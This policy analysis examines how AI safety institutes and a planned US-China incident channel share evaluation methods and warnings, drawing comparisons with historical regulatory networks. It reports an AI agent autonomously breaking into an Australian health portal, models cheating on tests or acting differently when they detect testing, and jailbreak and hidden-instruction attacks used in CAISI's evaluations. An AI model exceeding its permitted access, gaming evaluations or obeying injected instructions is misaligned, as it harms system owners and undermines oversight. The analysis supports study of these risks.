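In February 2026 the Network published eight points on which its members agreed and five open questions. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists them. The members agreed, for instance, that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are. They also agreed that evaluators should consider different languages because safeguards may not work equally well in all of them.

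They completed a more detailed guide in July, when they met in Seoul alongside a machine learning conference. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is aimed at third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers.

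An evaluator first decides why it is running the test and defines exactly what it wants to measure. It then looks for an existing set of questions that measures this and checks that they are neither too easy nor too hard. It should also consider contamination, which happens when a model has seen the questions or their format in training and scores higher than it would on new ones.

The next step is capability elicitation, which means adjusting the model's instructions and settings until it performs as well as the test's purpose requires. A model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another, so a careless evaluator can underestimate the model's abilities.

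Elicitation can also produce scores that are too high. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model's true success rate is 50 per cent with every prompt. If chance affects each score independently, the best of the 20 will average about 59 per cent. The evaluator could easily report 59 per cent and attribute the increase to the prompt rather than to chance.

The guide therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets. Evaluators explore the model's behaviour with two to five questions, use 70 to 80 per cent to tune the prompts and settings, and keep 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. They should not look at the final set while tuning. The guide calls failing to keep the sets separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

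When there are few questions, holding some back for the final score makes that score less precise. With 100 questions, the final score might be based on only 25. If the true success rate is 50 per cent, the standard error is 10 percentage points, so two institutes that held back different questions could plausibly report 40 and 60 per cent for the same model. The guide treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and recommends that evaluators calculate how many questions they need and report the uncertainty.

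Evaluators should also record the version of the model, the company that hosts it and whether its safeguards are on. They should keep full logs and read some of them, because a model can get a high score by cheating, for example by finding the answers online. A model may also behave differently if it detects signs of testing. Evaluators can report when its output mentions this, but the members have no settled way to measure awareness that does not appear in the output.

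The members also had not agreed on what evaluators with little money should test first, or whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. The guide does not cover tests of AI agents in any detail, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promises further guidance, particularly on agents.

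The 2026 guide's most important omission is how to interpret test results. In 2024 the members planned to work on a shared approach to this, but the guide explicitly excludes it. As in the nuclear test ban talks, governments could accept the same measurement and still disagree about what to do with it.

The guide builds mainly on a NIST draft, and NIST has said that the earlier consensus reflects much of CAISI's work. The guide therefore requires little of the United States, though the other members may still benefit from a common method.

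### What an institute can pass on

Institutes can share methods more easily than results, because sharing a method need not reveal anything about a company's product. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, suggests that for any information that might be useful to the Network, the two institutes ask whether it contains a company's private information or sensitive research, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security.

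If both answers are no, the institutes should share the information by default. If either is yes, they should keep it from the Network for now, though they might share it with a trusted ally. In unclear cases, the decision depends on each government's priorities. Thurnherr applies the test to general categories.

| Share by default | Decide case by case | Keep from the whole Network |
|---|---|---|
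| Testing standards and software | Test results, once the company has released the model | Test results before release |
| Risk management standards | Detailed testing methods | Access to unreleased models |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Risk estimates and forecasts | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |
| Lessons on running an institute | Unfinished research | Model weights and trade secrets |

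The third column includes much of what another government would want in an emergency. Under this scheme, the institutes would agree on what counts as an incident but would not normally send the whole Network detailed reports of incidents at AI companies. Thurnherr sensibly argues that a leaked report could show thieves how to steal a model, and that a larger group is more likely to leak. But an ally that learns of a dangerous capability only when the model is released has had no time to protect its own systems.

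The categories are also very broad, as Thurnherr acknowledges. A warning that a new model is unusually good at breaking into hospital software could omit the model's inner workings and the details of the test. She accepts that the institutes could share less detailed incident reports, and the same approach could work for early test results.

The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada) recommends a similar compromise for published reports. Evaluators should explain enough for others to understand and trust their results, but withhold details such as dangerous biological or cyber test questions, partly because publishing them would help people misuse a model and partly because future models might train on them.

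Companies can stop cooperating with an institute that shares too much. The British institute's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others are voluntary (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). If it expects to test ten more models from one company, and passing on an early result adds a 20 per cent chance that the company will stop cooperating, the institute would lose two future tests on average by sharing the result. It might accept that loss to warn an ally of an attack, but probably not to give the ally a routine progress report.

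CAISI signed testing agreements with three companies in May 2026, but some of its testing is classified. A foreign institute normally cannot see classified results unless the US government decides to release them, even if the company has no objection.

### Washington restricts British access

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until US agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners.

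Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that earlier in the year, the US government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

The American reasoning has some force. If a model can find unknown weaknesses in government software, officials have good reason to fix them before more people can use the model. But the same reasoning applies to allies. British hospitals and ministries also have weaknesses in their software, and the British institute cannot use the model to help find them because it does not have access.

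The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the missing model in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He added that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The institute could therefore continue its work despite the American request, but it could no longer decide with the companies alone which models to test.

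The United States withdrew the request after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. That count seems to start from Politico's report on 24 September, so the institute was without Mythos 5.1 for longer than that. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* attributes the news of the withdrawal to the *Telegraph*.

The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. These accounts give no evidence that the institutes' own contacts settled the dispute, which was about which governments should see a powerful technology first. CAISI had no authority to overrule the White House.

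### Agreements among middle powers

The United Kingdom had begun looking for partners besides the United States even before the September dispute. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the country would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Other countries had become interested in the British institute after it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos that month and found that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Kendall insisted that these partnerships would not weaken the relationship with the United States.

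The United Kingdom and Australia signed a memorandum in May under which the British institute and a newly created Australian one will share what they learn about AI capabilities and risks, carry out joint research and exchange staff. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* adds that the British institute already had similar agreements with bodies in other major economies. The staff exchanges may be the most valuable part for the new institute, because its staff can learn the practical details of testing from people who do it every day.

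Canada and South Korea followed with a memorandum of understanding on 8 July. Their institutes will exchange information on risks, testing methods and evaluations, consult regularly, and support common international standards for testing frontier AI. They also plan to share expertise on AI-generated content. In *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026), Myuhng-Joo Kim, the head of the Korean institute, compares the institute to a "sherpa" rather than a regulator.

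On 13 October the United Kingdom and Canada renewed their 2024 Science of AI Safety Partnership, which they now call an AI security partnership. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three priorities: compatible security standards, more information-sharing, and regular technical exchanges on new capabilities and risks. The two countries' institutes will also explore exchanging staff and coordinating their evaluations.

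The British and Canadian governments plan to use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes is an intelligence-sharing group made up of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its channels already have rules for handling secrets, which the Network's mission statement lacks. But six of the Network's ten members are outside the Five Eyes, so countries such as Japan and Kenya would receive this information only if someone chose to share it with them.

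This fits Thurnherr's suggestion that institutes share sensitive information only with selected allies. It could also leave the Network with the least sensitive material. Linking every pair of its ten members would take 45 memoranda, which is manageable compared with the thousands securities regulators would have needed. But if the memoranda had different rules, an institute would find it hard to know what it could pass on to whom.

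The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the country to act as an "honest broker" in drawing up global principles for frontier AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute is well suited to that role in highly technical areas, because it has strong specialists and does not belong to either AI superpower. Several other national institutes already use the institute's free testing software, Inspect.

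The British institute gets most of its advantage from testing American models before release, and the White House has shown that it can interrupt that testing. President Trump has also dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". The institute doesn't need American approval to help other countries learn to test models, but it would have much less to tell them about unreleased American models if Washington objected again.

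### The breach of an Australian health portal

On 23 September 2026, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June and accessed files, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Business Standard describes it as one of the first known cases of an AI agent hacking a public agency on its own.

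The breach came a month after Australia and the United Kingdom signed their memorandum, and Australia had belonged to the Network since its launch. It is unclear from these reports whether any institute had privately warned the Australian government. The public disclosure came about three months after the breach, but officials may have known earlier.

An institute would have struggled to discover the breach on its own. The British institute mostly tests models before release. Such tests can show that a model is able to break into a website, but not that an agent is doing so in a particular country. Evidence of the June breach would have been in OpenAI's records or those of the portal's operator. An institute could have given a warning only if OpenAI had first noticed the breach and reported it to that institute.

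An institute that learned of the breach would have had to decide for itself whether to tell Australia. The Network's mission statement does not mention incidents or set a deadline for reporting them. According to ITPro, the British-Australian memorandum includes sharing information on "emerging AI capabilities, risks, and harms", which could cover a breach, but ITPro does not mention a duty to report one. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by telling Australia directly, since it would have known whose website its agent had entered.

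On 9 October President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Under such a rule, US officials could learn about the next breach of this kind soon after the company did. A foreign government would still depend on the company or US officials to warn it.

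## The US-China channel on AI incidents

China does not belong to the Network, so the institutes' memoranda and joint tests give American officials no way to warn Beijing that an AI agent has broken into a Chinese computer system. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a separate channel for AI incidents. Two months later they had not said publicly what it would cover or who would run it. Politicians responsible for the economy have led the talks, though much of the work would need specialists.

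### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats and White House national security staff ran the meeting. Each side used it partly to complain, the Americans about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions on technology. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

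AI came up again when President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to the South China Morning Post (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said afterwards that the presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that the two countries would begin a formal dialogue on governing it. A commentary from Fudan University, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), credited the visit with making discussion of AI more pragmatic. Other Chinese commentators were more suspicious. According to Asia Times (2026), they argued that Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the AI race, and they expected it to tighten its controls on China anyway.

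US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident channel to a Chinese delegation led by Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Beijing accepted the proposal within a week, during Xi's state visit to Washington.

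In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the next summit would take the dialogue further. Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for US-China relations. They expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

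### What each government has confirmed

The two governments described the September agreement in nearly identical words. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. Each announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China promised it "in November 2026". Neither text sets a deadline for opening the channel.

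Other claims come from one government, or the two governments have described the matter differently.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed | Agreed |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Calling the technology "super intelligence" | The presidents agreed to use the term | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Exchanging methods for testing models | Bessent expects it | Not in the September text |
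| Humans in military decisions | Bessent says the presidents agreed | Xi called for human control of AI in general |

The disagreement over the name is harmless, but it shows how far the American and Chinese accounts can diverge. The White House said in a fact sheet that both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with Trump's preferred term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). When asked, the Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. It said it "attaches importance" to the American position, Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported, and kept using "AI" in its own statement.

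The claim about military decisions matters much more. After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The second half is weaker than the first because it leaves room for autonomy in actions a government considers minor. No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

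China's account of Xi's remarks is broader and vaguer. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent may have reported a private exchange accurately, but a Chinese general could not be expected to follow a rule that his government has not written down, and an American official would have trouble showing that China had broken it.

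Trump's own account was no more specific. He told NBC that he and Xi thought some minimal guardrails would be good. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

### The missing details

Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the text would define an incident, and whether the definition would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. He also asked who would handle communications on each side. The Shenzhen summit produced no public answer to either question. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the scope and operation of the arrangement remained unclear. It said the governments had agreed "in principle to explore" a notification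 mechanism, a weaker commitment than the September promise to establish a channel. The newspaper may have used those words loosely, but nobody had announced that the channel was open.

Each of Wu's examples would need a different official to respond. A financial regulator would know most about a market crash, and a cybersecurity agency about an intrusion. If someone stole a model, its developer would probably be the first to know, and might not want a foreign government to find out. The two countries also agreed in September to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. If an AI agent entered a military network, officials would have to decide quickly which channel to use.

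The definition also needs a threshold for how serious an event must be. Warnings will often come too late if it covers only events that have already caused damage in the other country. If it covers every attempt by an AI agent to get past a security control, officials there could receive so many reports that they miss the dangerous one. Governments would also have to decide whether to include a dangerous ability that a developer finds in testing, before any incident has happened.

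The clearest use for a channel is to prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that OpenAI's agents had hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal. If a similar agent got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, he wrote, it was unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

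A telephone call would help only a little, because a government that had launched an attack could also call it an accident. Suppose Chinese officials find an American company's AI agent inside an electricity company's network and think there is a 30 per cent chance that Washington sent it. Washington then tells them it was an accident. If Washington would say this 90 per cent of the time after a real accident and 60 per cent after an attack, the officials should lower their estimate only to about 22 per cent.

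Now suppose Washington also sends the developer's logs, which show what instructions the agent had and what it did. It would still send them 90 per cent of the time after an accident, but after an attack it could produce convincing logs only 10 per cent of the time. The officials' estimate of the chance of an attack then falls to about 5 per cent. This works only if someone in Beijing can tell a genuine log from a forged one and someone in Washington can get the log from the company quickly.

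### Politicians in charge, with specialists underneath

The channel is a borderline case of cooperation between technical agencies. The US Treasury and the office of a Chinese vice premier are outside the two foreign ministries, but Bessent and He are senior politicians who answer directly to their presidents. Keohane and Nye's definition of transgovernmental relations excludes contacts under such close political direction.

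The planned work requires more technical expertise than the officials leading it have. Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As Treasury secretary, he can approve that exchange but cannot carry it out himself.

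Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough capacity to "reduce the need for presidential intervention in every dispute". If the governments give the work to agencies, the channel could resemble the arrangements among securities regulators; otherwise, each warning may have to wait for a politician's approval.

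CAISI is the obvious American candidate for exchanging test methods. It already tests frontier models, has agreements with their developers and helps write voluntary standards. It is less suitable for handling incidents, because its mandate does not include warning foreign governments and developers are supposed to report security incidents to Trump's AI task force. The task force could run the American end of the channel while CAISI handled the talks on testing, if they shared what they learned with each other.

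China has no single equivalent of CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025, presents itself as the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. It connects existing universities, laboratories and research organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and represents them in international discussions. Its members have the expertise to compare test methods with CAISI, but the association is not a regulator and cannot order a Chinese company to hand over a model or a log.

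Chinese ministries and agencies have that kind of authority. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates public generative AI services, many of which must register with it before they launch. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the technology industry and much of its standards work. China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, already deals with foreign teams about network attacks. The Cyberspace Administration or CNCERT would be a natural contact for an incident, while the association would be a better partner for discussing test design.

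If the work were split this way, American specialists could have a productive discussion about testing with an association of research organisations and still hear nothing from it in an emergency. In January 2020, China CDC had the relevant laboratory result but needed another body's permission to release it. The association would be in an even weaker position, because it has no official powers and its members depend on the government for much of their funding and access.

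### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

Another difficulty with CAISI as a partner for China is that the Commerce Department has told it to assess China's AI. The new mandate Howard Lutnick gave CAISI in 2025 included evaluating the AI systems of "adversaries", the spread of foreign AI systems, and possible security weaknesses or malign influence in those systems.

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better than the DeepSeek models on almost all of them. Its lead was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where it solved over 20 per cent more tasks.

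The security results were worse for DeepSeek. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique to get the models to ignore their safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. CAISI also hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents would read during a task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on the American models.

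These findings are useful to anyone who runs the models, including Chinese companies. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so outside researchers can download them and repeat the tests without having to trust CAISI.

CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own servers but used some of the American models through their developers' services. Those services can include filters that a downloaded model lacks, so part of the gap in security may come from the filters rather than the models. The comparison is still fair for a company choosing which product to use, since the filters protect the company too, but it is less fair as a measure of how carefully each developer trained its model.

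CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of what it considered inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. A Chinese official is unlikely to accept as neutral a testing body that counts agreement with the Chinese government as a defect, though the measure may matter to American users. Lutnick made acceptance harder by presenting the report as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

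Similar evaluations have not settled how worried Americans should be about China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones, yet many people in Washington still described China as catching up or about to win. When she asked how far ahead the United States would have to be before it felt comfortable slowing down, nobody she spoke to had a clear answer. CAISI can measure the gap, but officials have not decided how large a lead would be enough.

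None of this rules CAISI out. American and Soviet seismologists in the 1950s also worked for rival governments, but they could still agree on how to build a control post. CAISI's record is a bigger obstacle when it judges a Chinese model than when it explains how it runs a test. A Chinese laboratory can try a CAISI method on its own models and keep it if it works, whatever the laboratory thinks of CAISI.

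### Earlier hotlines for cyberattacks

The United States has set up similar links before. Under President Barack Obama, it agreed with Russia to set up three links for cyber incidents. The two countries' computer emergency response teams would exchange technical information about malicious software. Officials could send urgent questions through the centres that already handled notifications about nuclear weapons. A direct telephone line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council.

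Before the 2016 presidential election, the Obama administration used the link between the nuclear centres to warn Moscow against interfering. The message got through, but hotlines are most useful for clearing up misunderstandings, and according to American intelligence agencies, the Russian hacking was deliberate.

Obama and Xi also agreed on a hotline, as part of a regular dialogue between ministers on cybercrime. Officials could use it when one country was not getting a satisfactory answer to a request for help with an investigation, which is a narrower purpose than crisis communication. Little is publicly known about how often officials used it, so it provides almost no evidence that a Chinese official would answer a call in an AI emergency.

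The link between emergency response teams may be the better model for AI. If an AI agent is moving through a hospital's network, the hospital's staff urgently need to know which accounts and internet addresses it is using and how to shut it down. A technical team can send and understand that information in minutes, while a deputy minister would have to pass it to someone else. Governments still need the political line to ask whether the other side intended the intrusion, because a technical team cannot speak for its president.

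### Trade officials and the chip dispute

Putting economic officials in charge has advantages. Bessent sat beside Trump in Shenzhen and can get a decision from the president in a way that the head of CAISI cannot. Bessent and He Lifeng also have other reasons to stay in contact. They manage a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027, and the two countries now have a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment that need regular attention. This contact makes the AI channel less likely to lapse than one used only in emergencies.

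A Treasury secretary can also bargain across subjects. Verdier criticized networks of regulators because a regulator who wants a concession has nothing to offer in another field. If China thought that reporting incidents would mostly benefit the United States, Bessent could offer something on tariffs in return. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks on AI, though Chan considered anything like an arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

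The drawback is that the officials who are supposed to make AI safer are also competing over it. In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). A Chinese official who sent him a report about a dangerous new model would have to assume that he would also read it as information about a competitor.

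The export rule of November 2026 showed how close the two subjects are. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department announced restrictions on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres outside China. Washington already restricted direct sales of such chips, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries. The new rule covers certain centres that provide large amounts of computing power remotely to companies headquartered in China. It took effect on 19 November, the day of the Trump-Xi summit in Shenzhen. In guidance published on 1 December, the department said some operators already providing these services would need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

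The rule could seriously slow some Chinese developers. A person familiar with the operations of Moonshot, a leading developer, said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all access to computing power abroad. The effect will vary because other companies rely more on chips inside China. Some, including Zhipu and DeepSeek, have been working with the Chinese company Huawei to build systems around its processors.

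Bessent's Treasury and the State Department helped draft the latest restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. CAISI is not independent of the restrictions either, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which wrote them. If CAISI asked a Chinese laboratory how well its newest model performed, the laboratory could reasonably wonder whether its answer would help another part of the department decide which chips to restrict next.

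That suspicion could stop a government from giving a warning it would otherwise give. Suppose a Chinese developer finds that its agent has entered an American hospital's network. Beijing values the benefit of reporting this, mainly a lower risk of retaliation, at 20. But the report would reveal what the model can do, and Beijing thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Washington would respond with new chip restrictions, a harm it values at 100. The expected harm is 30, so Beijing stays silent. If a rule against using incident reports for export controls cut that chance to 10 per cent, the expected harm would be 10, and Beijing would report the incident. The securities regulators' memorandum has a limit of this kind on how a regulator may use what it receives, but neither government has announced one for AI incidents.

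China could also link the subjects by suspending the channel in response to American restrictions. On 17 November it threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead with the new rule. But it did not cancel the summit, and in its account of the meeting it called for cooperation on AI safety without mentioning chips. This suggests that both governments want to keep the subjects apart, but the evidence is not strong, because Beijing had other reasons to receive Trump warmly. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thought China was trying to preserve its relationship with him in order to stop further export controls.

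Chips are also the most obvious thing Washington could offer in exchange for more openness. In the dispute over audit inspections, the threat of losing access to American stock markets helped persuade China to open its audit files, but only because China could expect the threat to end once it complied. The United States has made no comparable offer on chips. It restricts them to stay ahead in AI, and that motive would remain even if China reported every incident promptly.

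## What the channels that worked had in common

In all the channels that worked, each agency had the power to do what it had promised. An agency whose task is to give warnings also seems to need permission to speak in a crisis, and a penalty for staying out matters when a country would rather not take part. A shared way to measure and a later formal rule both help, but some channels worked without them. The cases cannot show whether starting with a small group is better, because the countries in the small groups were also like-minded.

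A channel works, in this sense, if its members carry out the agreed task even when it is inconvenient for one of them.

| Channel | Task | Agency's own legal powers | Could members measure the object? | Cost of staying out | Political protection | What weakened or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank supervisors | Divide up supervision, set minimum capital | Strong over their own banks | Reported capital, but not how strict supervisors were | Pressure from the US and UK | Central bank governors, later the G20 | Banks' lobbying and lax national rules |
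| Securities and audit regulators | Share investigation files, inspect auditors | Strong at home, none abroad | Yes, by checking the files | Lower standing in IOSCO; a US trading ban | Heads of state after 2001; US Congress | Secrecy laws, especially China's |
| Government seismologists | Design and test a monitoring network | Few, but they needed few | Yes, but small explosions less reliably | None | The Geneva disarmament conference | In 1958, new data and no agreed threshold |
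| Nuclear laboratories | Protect bomb material | Over their own sites, with government approval | Partly, because some plants hid material | Loss of US money and equipment | The US energy department and Russia's atomic ministry | Russia: a deadline from Congress, then Crimea. China: spying allegations |
| Disease control agencies | Share warnings and virus data | China CDC could not warn the public | Yes, with laboratory tests | None | Health ministries, at first | A Chinese order not to publish; US staff cuts |
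| Standards bodies | Write common technical documents | None | Compatibility, but good management less easily | Less say over the text | Companies that want one market | Commercial rivalry and suspicion of spying |
| AI safety institutes | Develop and run joint tests | Mostly none | Partly, because scores depend on the set-up | Little | Their own governments | White House limits on access to models |
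| US-China AI channel | Warn of AI incidents | No agency named yet | No agreed definition of an incident | None announced | The two presidents | Untested, but the chip dispute threatens it |

The most useful comparisons are between two episodes in the same row, because the agencies are the same in both and something else must explain the difference. The US and Chinese disease control agencies shared data quickly in 2013 and slowly in 2020. American inspectors got full access to Chinese audit files only after Congress changed the law. Comparing bank supervisors with seismologists is less informative because they differ in almost every respect.

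If even one channel worked without a condition, that condition is not necessary. A condition that every successful channel has met may not be necessary either, since a later channel could work without it.

### Authority to act at home

IOSCO admits a securities regulator to its memorandum only once the regulator has the legal powers to answer requests. Silvers (2021) illustrates the work involved with an example modelled on real applications. A regulator decides to join in January, proposes a law to remove obstacles such as bank secrecy, and applies in April. A team from other regulators, usually nine people, checks the application. The law takes effect the following January and the regulator signs in February, more than 13 months after deciding to join.

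The seismologists in the Group of Scientific Experts could not regulate anyone, but they had promised only designs and trials, which their governments had appointed them to produce. Over twenty years, they designed and tested a monitoring system. China CDC, by contrast, could sequence a virus in January 2020 but could not publish the result without permission.

An agency therefore needs authority over the particular thing it promises. A partner can check this in advance by reading the law, as IOSCO does, whereas goodwill is much harder to check. In *Even Giants Need a Club*, Bach and Newman (2005) make the related argument that influence depends on the capacity of a country's regulators as well as the size of its market.

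### A shared way to measure

The seismologists' trials let them find and correct mistakes because they had agreed on what to record. Similarly, the American audit inspectors could confirm full access in 2022 because they had defined it beforehand.

Securities regulators, however, exchange information thousands of times a year without a common measure. Silvers points out that the memorandum is not meant to produce uniform rules and does not, and that it works between countries with very different legal procedures. A regulator that asks for bank records can see whether they arrive, though it may not know whether they are complete.

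A precise measure is not enough by itself. Bank supervisors had one in the 8 per cent capital minimum, but some members loosened the definition of capital. A shared measure matters most when an agreement sets a limit, because two countries that measure differently will disagree about whether either has exceeded it.

### A small first group

Several of the channels that worked were small, at least at first. Twelve countries founded the Basel Committee, and only eight regulators signed IOSCO's memorandum in its first year. Ahdieh notes that when the bank Dexia failed in 2008, the authorities of Belgium, France and Luxembourg successfully coordinated their response. The much larger Basel Committee, by contrast, had never settled how to share the cost of a failed bank.

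The channel between the American and Chinese disease control agencies failed in 2020 even though it had only two members, while ISO's committee published its standard on basic AI terms after 35 countries voted on the draft.

The effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of similar interests. IOSCO's first signatories already had the powers the memorandum required, and three neighbours dealing with a shared bank have plenty of reasons to cooperate. The legal scholar Chris Brummer, whose argument Ahdieh summarises, thinks exclusive membership is what matters. He treats the memorandum as a "club" of regulators committed to a higher standard of enforcement. If he is right, a group can grow as large as IOSCO's has, as long as it keeps its entry test.

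Studies with larger samples differ on whether informal bodies are smaller than formal organisations. *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) identified 149 informal bodies in which senior representatives of at least three governments meet repeatedly without a treaty or a permanent secretariat. These had 24 members on average, compared with 37 for formal organisations. *The New Terrain of Global Governance* (Roger and Rowan, 2022) used a different definition of informal bodies and found that they were similar in size to formal ones.

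### A penalty for staying out

China opened its audit files when its companies faced a US trading ban, after a memorandum alone had achieved little in nine years. IOSCO applied milder pressure in 2005 when, according to Silvers, it gave its members five years to sign its memorandum or risk losing their voting rights. Some countries added commercial pressure. Markets Media reported that India required foreign investors in its shares and mutual funds to live in a country that had signed either IOSCO's memorandum or a bilateral one with the Indian regulator.

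Governments faced no such penalty for staying out of the seismologists' group, and Russian nuclear sites received American money and equipment for cooperating. A penalty therefore seems necessary only when a country would gain more by staying out.

Countries outside a group can become harder to persuade as the group grows. Silvers warns that businesses trying to avoid oversight may move to countries that have not joined. Suppose ten countries share 100 units of this business equally, so each has 10. If eight join and their business moves to the other two, those two have 50 each. A penalty large enough to persuade the first eight may then be too small to persuade the last two.

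The channel itself can make pressure easier to accept. Ahdieh quotes the legal scholar Amir Licht's suggestion that a smaller country may find it "more respectable to yield to IOSCO than to the SEC".

Membership in a technical network may also affect whether a country enforces the rules it adopts under pressure. Bach and Newman (2010), in *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence*, studied insider-trading rules in 116 countries between 1977 and 2006. Countries with direct ties to powerful regulators were more likely to adopt such rules, while members of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) were more likely to enforce them. Countries that were already serious about enforcement may have been more eager to join IOSCO, so membership may not have caused the difference. But the result fits what happened in Asian bank regulation after 1997, when governments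 adopted new rules under outside pressure and then ignored them.

### Permission to speak in a crisis

In January 2020, China CDC had the sequence of the new virus and direct contact with its American counterpart, but no permission to publish. A laboratory in Shanghai published the sequence without permission, but governments cannot rely on someone taking that risk.

Permission to share bad news in a crisis overlaps with authority at home, but an agency can have that authority in ordinary times and lose it when the news is bad. Chinese scientists released the bird flu sequences immediately in 2013. A channel that has to carry warnings probably needs permission agreed in advance.

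This conclusion depends heavily on one outbreak. The 2020 virus was also harder to be open about than the 2013 one. Most of the other channels never had to deliver urgent bad news, so their successes are not evidence either way.

### A later formal rule

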